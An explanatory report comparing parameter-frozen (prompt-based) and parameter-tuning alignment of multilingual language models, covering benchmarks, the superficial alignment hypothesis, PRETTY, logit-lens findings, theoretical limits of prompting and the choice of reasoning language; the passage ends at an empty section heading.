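# Aligning multilingual language models by prompting alone, compared with fine-tuning

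## What does it mean to align a multilingual model without changing its weights?

A multilingual language model reads and writes text in many languages. Such models usually work better in English than in most other languages, mainly because developers have far more English text to train them on. Developers can try to narrow this gap by training the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. Researchers call this parameter-tuning alignment. In parameter-frozen alignment, developers keep the weights fixed and change only the prompt. For example, they might translate the question into English first, or add an instruction or some solved examples.

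### Weights, training and prompts

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside it, and a large model has billions of them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokeniser, which splits the text, often produces many more tokens for a sentence in a low-resource language (one with little training text) than for the same sentence in English. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The model produces translations, arithmetic and refusals this way, so apart from the chance involved in picking tokens, its behaviour depends on its weights and the tokens so far.

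Pretraining starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ), where θ is the weights and x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text and so may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

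Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the same kind of adjustment using example requests paired with good answers, after which the model answers requests. Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model towards answers the second model scores highly.

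Any of these stages can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of numbers, often newly added ones, while the rest stay fixed. LoRA, the most common variety, keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, training only these two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. Another variety, IA3, trains vectors that scale some of the model's internal signals up or down.

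A prompt is all the text that a model receives before it begins its answer, including the user's question and any added instructions, examples or documents. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for developers, gives one of the simplest multilingual examples. An instruction at the start of the conversation tells the model to respond in French whatever language the user writes in. The model's weights don't change, and the effect lasts only while the instruction stays in the prompt.

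### How large the gap is in 2026

The same page from Anthropic gives current scores on Global-MMLU, a translated version of a long multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. Five of the fourteen non-English languages are enough to show the pattern:

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
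| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The strongest model has little gap left to close on this test, but the smallest still does much worse in Yoruba than in English, and the ratio makes that gap look smaller than it is. If a model got 90% of the English questions right, scoring 87.0% as high in Yoruba would mean getting about 22 questions in a hundred wrong, compared with 10 in English.

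Scores relative to English were much lower a year earlier. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed Claude Opus 4 at 78.9% of its English score in Yoruba and 89.5% in Swahili. The weakest model in its table reached 46.1% in Yoruba. That table used a different translation of the exam, and the new scores come from models reasoning at their highest effort setting. These differences may explain some of the rise, though hardly all of it.

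Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average accuracy of 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. It also warns that output quality varies by language, and an average over 42 languages cannot show which ones lag. Translated exams also carry over what an English-language examiner thought worth asking, whereas INCLUDE draws its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE, compared with 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The questions differ, so the lower score might reflect harder exams as much as weaker local knowledge.

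Multiple-choice exams also test how well a model reads a language but hardly test how well it writes it. *Round-trip* tests, in which a model translates text through other languages and back again, test both. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Flash averaged 93.0 on routes through high-resource languages, 91.6 on medium-resource routes and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model on the low-resource routes, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 64.4. Translation is nevertheless improving. *M-GATE* (2026) compared models by release date and found that the average score for low-resource languages had risen from 0.33 to 0.51, with the best recent models at roughly 0.74, while the average for high-resource languages had risen only from 0.82 to 0.85.

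How much performance drops between English and low-resource languages depends heavily on the model. On *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini-3.7-Flash fell from 99.2 in English to 96.4 in low-resource languages on mathematics, and from 87.9 to 81.7 on reading comprehension. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, degraded severely. This matters for the choice between prompting and training because open-weight models are the ones outsiders can freely retrain.

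When the questions are medical, a model's weaker performance in some languages could hurt someone. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in English and eight other languages. The largest drops were in Swahili and Zulu. Scores in Thai, which the benchmark also classes as lower-resource, dropped about as much as those in Japanese and Chinese. The middle half of the models' scores spanned 8.5 percentage points in English and 44.4 in Zulu. Three models specialised for medicine still scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower in the lower-resource languages than in the higher-resource ones, so extra training on a subject does not by itself remove a language gap.

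### Two senses of "alignment"

All these figures concern cross-lingual alignment. A model is aligned in this sense if it performs equally well, and gives matching answers, when the same request comes in different languages. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee matching answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in English and 70 of the same 100 in Swahili, it may have answered as few as 40 correctly in both languages. In that case, whether the user gets a correct answer to any of the other 60 depends only on the language.

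A clean measurement of how language affects comprehension has to change only the language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) comes close by keeping the question, content, reference answer and model constant and varying only the language of the passage that contains the evidence. Comprehension was still worse across the 16 target languages, even with Portuguese rather than English as the baseline.

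In AI safety, "alignment" normally has a different meaning. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making models behave in line with human expectations, societal values, legal standards and ethical principles. The survey divides it into functional alignment, which concerns doing tasks accurately and reliably, and normative alignment, which concerns safety, ethics and individual users' preferences. Value alignment in this sense includes helpfulness, safety and respect for cultural norms.

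A model can be consistent across languages without being aligned with human values, and the reverse is also possible. A model that gives the same dangerous medical advice in every language is consistent but badly aligned with human values. One that refuses to help with a crime in English but helps in Zulu is neither consistent nor well aligned. For some requests, matching answers would be a mistake. Someone who asks in Japanese how to behave at a funeral probably wants to know about Japanese funerals, so a translation of the answer an American would get serves them poorly. *A survey of multilingual large language models* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that, because of cultural differences, understanding is not fully parallel between languages.

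Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "parameter-frozen alignment" in a preprint of their survey, *Multilingual Large Language Model*, and the journal *Patterns* published the later version in January 2025. The term originally had the cross-lingual sense, referring to prompting methods that bring other languages closer to English. But a prompt can contain a safety rule as easily as a request to translate, so from here on this report uses the term for both senses of alignment.

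### The taxonomy of Qin and colleagues

Qin and colleagues sort tuning methods by the stage of training at which they act. The first stage is pretraining, either from scratch with text in many languages or continued with more text in the target language. The second is SFT with multilingual instructions, and the third is RLHF with multilingual preference data. The last is fine-tuning for a particular downstream task, such as translation, where developers may update all the weights or use PEFT.

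On the frozen side they distinguish four families of prompts:

- Direct prompting gives the model the request as it stands, with no added instruction, and relies on whatever links between languages the model already has.
- Code-switching prompting mixes words from two or more languages within one utterance.
- Translation alignment prompting puts the query into another language, in whole or in part, or has the model restate it there.
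- Retrieval-augmented alignment adds material from outside the model, such as documents with cultural or professional knowledge or well-chosen worked examples.

The families are not equally distinct. Direct prompting leaves the input unchanged, so it serves better as a baseline for the other three than as a separate method. The translation family ranges from translating a few key terms to prompting the model to restate a problem and reason about it in English. Qin and colleagues file prompts with five worked examples under retrieval, although a fixed set of examples needs no retrieval system. The scheme is still useful because it sorts methods by what happens to the text, which anyone can check by reading the prompt.

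### The distinction stated formally

Write M(x; θ) for the answer that a model with weights θ gives to an input x. Let y be a good answer, let ℓ be a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and let E stand for the average over the requests that matter, in all the languages that matter. Training has already produced some weights θ₀. Parameter-tuning alignment then looks for new weights:

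θ₁ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ( M(x; θ), y ) ], starting from θ₀

Parameter-frozen alignment keeps θ₀ and looks for a function g that rewrites the input:

g₁ = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ( M(g(x); θ₀), y ) ]

Here G is the set of rewritings under consideration, and direct prompting is the case g(x) = x. In practice, researchers often only approximate the minimisation by writing a few templates and keeping the one that scores best. Training programs follow a gradient, a calculation of how each weight should move to reduce the penalty. The wording of a prompt cannot be adjusted this way, because there are no small steps from one word to a better one.

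The function g may itself use the model. When a model translates a Bengali question into English before answering it, g(x) is the English translation, which M produces in a first call with weights θ₀. Answering the question and translating the answer back into Bengali each take another call to M with the same weights.

The formulas also show that prompting can reach only behaviours that θ₀ already produces for some input. This limit is looser than it sounds, because g can add information the model lacks, such as a passage from a Yoruba encyclopaedia. But the model still has to be able to use the information, and if it can barely read Yoruba, the passage will help little until someone translates it.

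### Boundary cases

Some methods with "frozen" or "prompt" in their names involve training. Soft prompts and prefix tuning are the most likely to mislead. In these methods, developers place a short run of vectors (lists of numbers in the form the model uses internally for tokens) before the user's text. A training program adjusts these vectors by gradient while the original weights stay fixed. The vectors usually don't correspond to readable words. Finding them requires training data and access to the model's internals, so Qin and colleagues list soft-prompt prefixes with LoRA under PEFT, in the tuning category.

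Freezing part of a model during training is still tuning, because the rest of its weights change. In *ALIGNFREEZE*, Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) studied realignment, which trains a model to represent corresponding words in translated sentences by similar internal vectors. They froze half of the model's layers (its successive stages of computation), realigned the other half, then unfroze everything and fine-tuned the whole model on a task. With XLM-R Base, a small model of an older type that classifies text rather than writing it, freezing the lower half significantly improved part-of-speech tagging in 18 of 34 languages, compared with 11 when every layer was realigned.

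Some researchers use "cross-lingual alignment" to mean the similarity of these internal vectors, but training for similar vectors does not guarantee better answers. In the experiment, full realignment made XLM-R Base significantly worse in 8 of 12 languages at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It is therefore safer to define alignment by behaviour.

Some methods other than prompting also leave the weights unchanged. Pan and colleagues group training-free methods by whether they intervene before, during or after decoding, the loop that produces tokens. Methods used before decoding alter or screen the input. During decoding, activation steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, to push them in some direction. Other methods change the scores from which the software picks the next token, for instance by adding the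 difference between the scores of an aligned model and those of a reference model. Methods used after decoding filter or rewrite the output. In the notation above, steering and altered decoding keep θ₀ and x but change the computation M. Both often need access to a model's internals, which someone using a commercial model over the internet rarely has.

In their survey, Qin and colleagues describe parameter-frozen alignment in two slightly different ways. In one place they define it as alignment "achieved by prompting across languages"; in another they describe it as any alignment without parameter tuning and call prompting the most popular approach. The narrower definition makes for a clearer comparison with fine-tuning, because only the text given to the model changes.

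Even under the narrow reading, a prompting method may depend on training done elsewhere. A method that sends the question to Google's translation service relies on a system that Google trained at great expense on many languages, and a retrieval method may rely on a trained search model. Qin and colleagues count both methods as frozen, which fits the definition. A fair experiment would give the fine-tuned model the same translator or search system, or at least report how the prompted model performs without it.

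### Frozen from when?

According to Qin and colleagues, every prompting method in the four families builds on a model that has already been aligned by tuning its parameters. Models sold as English-only have often also been trained on some text in other languages, such as French. Qin and colleagues cite findings that even a small amount of multilingual text in pretraining, whether included deliberately or not, can markedly improve a model's performance in other languages.

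The weights θ₀ therefore already reflect a great deal of multilingual training, and the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning concerns *additional* training. Commercial models have already been tuned extensively before a developer prompts them. Anthropic, for example, describes post-training and fine-tuning Claude Fable 5.1 after pretraining, so a developer who writes a Swahili prompt for it starts with a model that has been through several rounds of tuning. An experiment that prompts a base model measures how much of this later training a prompt can replace. If the model has already had SFT and preference tuning, the experiment measures what a prompt can add to them, and a large gain in one setting does not imply a large gain in the other.

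## Why can a prompt bring out abilities the model does not show by default?

In *Prefix Text as a Yarn*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama2-7B, a base model Meta released in 2023, a plain instruction to translate English sentences into Ukrainian. Its output scored 0.2 on a translation measure that runs from 0 to 100. When they also supplied the first two tokens of a Ukrainian translation, the score rose to 24.1 with no change to the model's weights. The model could evidently translate into Ukrainian, at least modestly, but the instruction alone did not bring that ability out.

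### The superficial alignment hypothesis

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a prompt that sets the right style and format might achieve much of what later training does. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this hypothesis in *LIMA* and tested one consequence of it, that later training should need only a small number of examples. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, with no preference tuning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a same-size LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

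This evidence is indirect, since a thousand examples could change a model a great deal. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined directly how tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had a tuned Llama-2 model write answers, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. Across 1,000 examples, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The large differences mostly involved stylistic words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences became smaller as the answer went on.

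This method gave the base model the tuned model's preceding words at every position. The high agreement therefore shows that the base model could continue a good answer, but is weak evidence that it would have begun one. This is still encouraging for prompting, because a prompt can supply a beginning.

Critics have asked how much the hypothesis really claims. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that shallow methods achieve alignment to a certain degree, which leaves open how much of alignment is shallow. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

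C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or new weights, so prompting and fine-tuning can both be measured by program length. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but any working program gives an upper bound on it. A program of 3,992 bits (about 500 bytes) raised the base model Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

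Among the shortest programs, prompts mostly gave the best scores, but their gains were modest. Programs that carried training data, and longer ones that carried LoRA weights, scored higher. Developers' own post-training also raised the best achievable score. With SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached at most 58.4% in mathematics from the pretrained weights and 82.8% from the post-trained ones. Part of that rise may come from the benchmark's training problems, which the developers had included in post-training. The hypothesis therefore seems true to a degree. A few hundred bytes can bring out much of a model's ability, but reaching its best performance often takes more information than a prompt carries. French is also an easy case, and a model may have much less ability to bring out in Yoruba.

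Evidence from models' internals is similarly mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped the internal states for a text between base and post-trained versions of a model. From the middle layers onward, the swap did not change the model's judgement about the text, which supports the hypothesis. But post-training had also changed weights in the early layers and altered how the model drew on the text when processing the question, and these changes affected the quality of the judgement.

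### Two starting tokens instead of fine-tuning

Zhan and colleagues took the hypothesis across languages. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, and compared the result with the base model on translation. Their measure of agreement is

Agreement(K) = (1/L) Σₗ 1[ yₗ is in Bₗ(K) ]

L is the number of test cases. For case l, yₗ is the fine-tuned model's most probable next token after some text, and Bₗ(K) is the set of the base model's K most probable next tokens after the same text. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

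They computed this twice, first with the instruction alone, then with the instruction plus the first token of the fine-tuned model's answer. Adding that one token was enough to make the base model's next choice largely match the fine-tuned model's. Where the two models' top choices still differed, 90.8% of the fine-tuned model's choices were among the base model's top 20. This figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a base model that always outputs its most probable token would still output a different token from the fine-tuned model's choice in every one of those cases.

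Based on this finding, Zhan and colleagues proposed PRETTY, a method that supplies the first token or two of the answer and lets the base model continue. They tried three sources for these tokens: the fine-tuned model, a bilingual dictionary, and a separate translation model with 600 million parameters. The scores below are in spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into subword pieces before comparing it.

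| Llama2-7B with | English→Chinese | English→Ukrainian | Chinese→English | Ukrainian→English | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain instruction | 7.7 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Searched-for prompt | 5.9 | 11.0 | 24.3 | 34.2 | 18.9 |
| One token from a dictionary | 12.0 | 18.1 | 16.9 | 27.2 | 18.6 |
| Two tokens from the fine-tuned model | 13.3 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 33.6 | 23.4 |
| Two tokens from the translation model | 14.2 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 34.6 | 24.2 |
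| SFT instead of a prompt | 13.6 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 34.4 | 23.9 |

The prompt's results depended on the direction of translation, which the averages don't show. The prompt found by the search labels the source text with its language and ends with a label such as "Ukrainian Translation:". It did as well as fine-tuning for translation into English, but reached less than half the fine-tuned score for translation out of English. So ordinary wording was enough to show the base model what the task was, but the model needed something more to make it write in another language. Plain instructions are unreliable here. When Zhan and colleagues tried ten differently worded instructions in four directions, only 31.8% of attempts produced a translation of any quality.

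The first token of the answer has to fit the sentence as well as be in the target language. In English-to-Chinese translation, the only direction tested this way, starting the answer with a random Chinese token lowered the score from 7.7 to 6.2. Starting with a random Chinese modal verb raised it slightly, to 8.0, but lowered COMET, a second quality measure, from 72.0 to 68.3.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the best starting tokens come from another trained model and supply part of the answer. Anyone who has that translation model could use its whole translation, and the results table omits the model's own score. The dictionary is a more realistic source for a language with few resources, but it did much worse. Zhan and colleagues write that it still beats prompt engineering, but on average spBLEU it was slightly behind the searched-for prompt in the table above, and on four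 directions without English it lost by 13.1 to 14.1.

Two tokens of a translation are too few to account directly for a rise from 7.3 to 24.2. A side experiment, in which the task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, shows that the hint can work even when it is wrong. For Portuguese, the fine-tuned model's first label was correct only 3.7% of the time, yet supplying it raised the base model's precision from 39.8% to 49.1%, presumably because even a wrong label showed what a label looks like. In Chinese and Arabic, however, such labels lowered precision slightly.

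The study tested only two base models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, both small and old. SFT on general instructions is also a weak baseline for translation. On newer test sentences, which Llama2 had almost certainly not seen in pretraining, the method again came close to SFT. But both scored only 2.3 BLEU on translation into Hebrew, where starting tokens could not make up for Llama2's very limited ability in the language.

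The same basic technique also works on newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sets the language of that reasoning by starting it with the phrase "Okay, the user is asking", which is translated into the target language and contains no information about the answer.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

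Why should a token or two change so much? Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, offer an explanation in terms of probability. Pretraining text comes from many different processes, which they call tasks. An ideal predictor trained on such a mixture weighs every task by how well it explains the text so far:

P(next token | text) = Σ over tasks P(next token | text, task) × P(task | text)

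A prompt changes the second factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an English instruction the model gives a 95% probability to more English text and 5% to a Ukrainian translation. Suppose also that the correct first Ukrainian token has a probability of 0.2 if the text is a translation and 0.0001 if it is more English. Once that token appears, the odds in favor of translation become 0.05 × 0.2 to 0.95 × 0.0001, or roughly 105 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. A random Ukrainian word would raise that probability much less, because it would also be unlikely at the start of this translation.

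By the same reasoning, if the target is a single task to which pretraining gave some probability, some long enough prompt will make an ideal predictor behave almost optimally on it. There may be no such prompt if the target is a mixture of tasks or requires behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture. Genewein and colleagues illustrated this with small networks trained to predict coin flips, where every bias of the coin was equally likely in pretraining. A learned prefix could adapt a network to one coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prefix could adapt it fully to an even mixture of 20% coins and 80% coins, although changing the weights could, because the evidence in a prefix pushes the network towards one particular bias. Large language models approximate the ideal predictor, so the theory is only a guide to how they behave.

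### Do multilingual models work in English inside?

Meta trained Llama-2 on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, yet the model can complete tasks in Chinese. One explanation is that it does much of its processing in an internal representation that languages share, so what it learned from English text is available in Chinese too.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for this form with a technique called the logit lens. After each layer, a model holds a vector h for every token. Normally the model multiplies only the last layer's vector by a matrix U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

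p = softmax(U h)

The logit lens applies the same step to vectors from earlier layers, which shows what word the model would output if it stopped there. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then the French word *fleur*. The final layer gave the Chinese word for flower, but middle layers gave the English word "flower". Across three model sizes, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then the probability of the English word rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

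Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that in Llama-2 these representations lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They prefer this reading to the idea that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) applied three probes to the same internal states and got three different mixtures of languages, which suggests that the choice of probe matters. One of the probes, the tuned lens, is a version of the logit lens trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because that training would hide any intermediate use of English. The probes therefore disagree partly because of how they are designed, and an English word in a middle layer is weak evidence that a model "thinks in English".

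The evidence for shared concepts is stronger, because it comes from interventions. Researchers copy internal states from one run of a model into another and watch how the output changes. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) cites 2025 work that used such copying between languages to demonstrate language-independent concept representations. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) similarly describes models as encoding the output language and the concept separately, and experimenters can change either one alone. It also cites a finding that injecting English representations into a model can improve its performance.

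How much English matters seems to depend on the training data. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Chinese was the main internal language of a Llama model adapted to Chinese. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on a balanced set of languages rely on those languages internally.

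Models also tend to perform better in languages they represent more similarly to English. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl et al., 2026) measured how similarly six models represent English sentences and their translations in 44 languages. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, with 12 to 14 billion parameters. On a reading test with no English in the prompt, the correlation between accuracy and the best similarity measure for each model ranged from 0.70 to 0.97. For translation between two languages, each language's similarity to English predicted quality at least as well as their similarity to each other.

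Al Ali and colleagues take the translation result as new evidence that models use English as a pivot, but the correlations have other possible explanations. A language close to English inside Qwen3 is usually close to the other languages too, so it is hard to tell whether the model pivots through English or represents all the languages in a shared space. More training text in a language could also raise both its similarity to English and its scores.

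Interpretability researchers often describe three stages: the model maps the input language to shared concepts, works on those concepts, and maps the result to the output language. If this is roughly right, different prompts should repair different failures. If a model maps the input language poorly to the shared concepts, translating the question into English should help. If that stage works but the model drifts into English as it writes, a cue in the target language should help, which fits the pattern in the PRETTY results. Neither kind of prompt should help much with a problem the model cannot solve in English. In models trained on a more even mix of languages, switching the prompt to English should help less.

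### What a prompt may be unable to teach

In the cases so far, the model already had the ability. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) asks whether text placed before the input can also teach a model something new. Its argument starts from attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. For token i, an attention head assigns each token j a weight Aᵢⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The output tᵢ is the weighted sum of the vectors W xⱼ, where xⱼ represents token j and W is one of the model's weight matrices.

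Now put one extra token s in front, and let aᵢ be the attention that token i gives to it. The weights and the output become

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = aᵢ W s + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ

Suppose token i gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If the prefix takes half of the total, those shares fall to 30% and 15%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and this is true for any prefix. In this layer, the prefix can only shrink the old output and add a vector in a fixed direction, W s. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the attention weights, so it can make the model attend to different words.

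To test whether this limit matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained tiny transformers (the standard design for language models) on number tasks. They used learned prefixes, which are at least as powerful as text prompts because every text prompt corresponds to some prefix. After full fine-tuning, a model trained only to sort digits in ascending order could sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a prefix instead it failed completely. Another model was trained on four tasks in equal proportions, with nothing to indicate which one was wanted, and got each right about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix for any one of these tasks raised accuracy on it to at least 90%.

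Prefixes could also combine skills. A larger model was trained on those four tasks, which included sorting digits in ascending order and adding one to each digit, but never on the two combined. With a prefix, it performed the combined task with 93% accuracy. On a new task, counting how often each digit occurs, the prefix reached only 1%. The number of trainable values does not explain this failure, because in a smaller model LoRA learned the counting task to 92% accuracy with as many trainable values as a prefix that scored 0%.

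The exact result covers only a single attention layer, with the prompt placed before an otherwise unchanged input. In deeper models, the prompt's effect on one layer changes the attention in the next, though Petrov and colleagues argue that this is still less flexible than fine-tuning. They leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models. An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning", but the later version changed "strictly" to "potentially".

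Several multilingual methods also fall outside these conditions. Translating a question replaces the words that the model attends to. PRETTY places its tokens after the input, and the paper leaves open whether its result holds for that position. Prompts can therefore do more in practice than the equations suggest. According to the paper, though, worked examples will probably fail at translation into a language the model has never seen.

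Later theory seems to contradict them, but it does not show that a sentence typed into an existing model can teach it an arbitrary skill. In a 2024 follow-up, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, the same three authors proved that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that learned vectors can make even an attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate a broad class of functions. The first two results concern transformers whose weights suit the purpose, and Hsu and Lai's depends on vectors that need not correspond to any words.

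In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that prompts made of ordinary tokens have limits that depend on length. When an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's average effect on it approaches zero. When the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the model tends to give the same answer to different questions of the same length. They also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The length results describe extremes and don't identify the number of tokens at which these problems begin, but Yu and colleagues use them to recommend keeping the prompt's length roughly proportional to the answer's.

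## Which language should the instructions, the reasoning and the answer be in?

Direct prompting leaves the user's request unchanged, and Qin and colleagues note that the model may then work in whichever language suits it best. Without translating the question, a developer who wants more control can choose the language of any added instruction, of the chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer), and of the answer itself. Experiments often change two of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

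Every row below uses the same small problem in Spanish: "Hay 3 coches en el aparcamiento y llegan 2 más. ¿Cuántos hay?" (There are 3 cars in the car park and 2 more arrive. How many are there?)

| Setting | Added instruction | Reasoning | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | None | Whatever the model writes by default | Hay 5 coches. |
| Native chain of thought | Resuelve el problema paso a paso en español. | Al principio hay 3 coches. Llegan 2 más. 3 + 2 = 5. | Hay 5 coches. |
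| English chain of thought | Solve the problem step by step in English. | There are 3 cars at first. 2 more arrive. 3 + 2 = 5. | There are 5 cars. |
| English reasoning, Spanish answer | Reason step by step in English, then answer in Spanish. | There are 3 cars at first. 2 more arrive. 3 + 2 = 5. | Hay 5 coches. |
| The same, with a Spanish instruction | Razona paso a paso en inglés y responde en español. | There are 3 cars at first. 2 more arrive. 3 + 2 = 5. | Hay 5 coches. |

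A maths benchmark usually checks only the number, so it would mark all five answers correct. The English answer is still of little use to someone who reads only Spanish.

Separating the working language from the answer language can help with other tasks too. *DeepSEA* had models summarise English articles in Southeast Asian languages, either directly or by writing an English summary and then translating it. For SEA-LION-v4-27B, a model adapted to the region, translating from an English summary raised the overlap with reference summaries by 4.4 points in low-resource languages and 1.0 in high-resource ones.

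### Results on school mathematics

Most comparisons of reasoning languages use MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems translated into ten languages. Qin and colleagues collected these results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, as percentages of correct answers:

| | Average of ten languages | Spanish | Bengali | Thai | Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 48.6 | 61.2 | 33.6 | 42.4 | 7.6 |
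| Native chain of thought | 51.0 | 70.4 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| English chain of thought | 57.8 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 22.0 |

In Spanish, writing out the steps helped, but the language of the steps made no real difference, since the scores differed by only 0.8 points, or two problems. In Telugu, reasoning in English nearly tripled the score the model got by answering directly, though it still solved only 55 of 250 problems. In Bengali, the model did worse when asked to reason in Bengali than when not asked to reason, so it seems that writing out steps can hurt when a model writes the language badly.

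These three rows come from one earlier paper, but the survey's full table combines results from several. In another paper's rows, the same model scores 41.1 with English prompting and 34.4 with native prompting, both well below the 48.6 for direct prompting. Differences in set-up between papers can evidently change the average as much as a change of language does, so only comparisons within one paper are very informative.

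The advantage of English has shrunk in newer models, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on MGSM, this time including the English originals. It scored 70.9 with no examples, 73.5 with eight examples reasoned in English, and 74.1 with eight reasoned in the question's language. But the model kept writing in the question's language even when the examples were in English, so the last two scores compare the languages of the examples and provide little evidence about which language the model should reason in.

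*DeepSEA* made a more direct comparison in 12 Southeast Asian languages. Its English setting used an English prompt with an instruction to reason in English, while its native setting translated the whole prompt into the target language and told the model to reason in that language. The English setting did as well or better on both maths and science. The gap was wider in low-resource languages and in science, where Gemma-3-12B and SEA-LION-v4 gained noticeably from English. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, Google's leading model of 2025, the two settings gave nearly identical maths scores. Because the instruction and the reasoning changed language together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

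For its main results, the benchmark prompted every model to reason in the language of the question. The maths scores of three 2026 models, Gemini-3.7-Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, were only 2.8 to 3.6 points lower in low-resource languages than on the English originals. If the problems are about as easy as they can get in English, switching to English reasoning could add at most roughly those few points for these models. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell much further, from 93.2 in English to 36.2 in low-resource languages.

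### Models that think in English whatever the user writes

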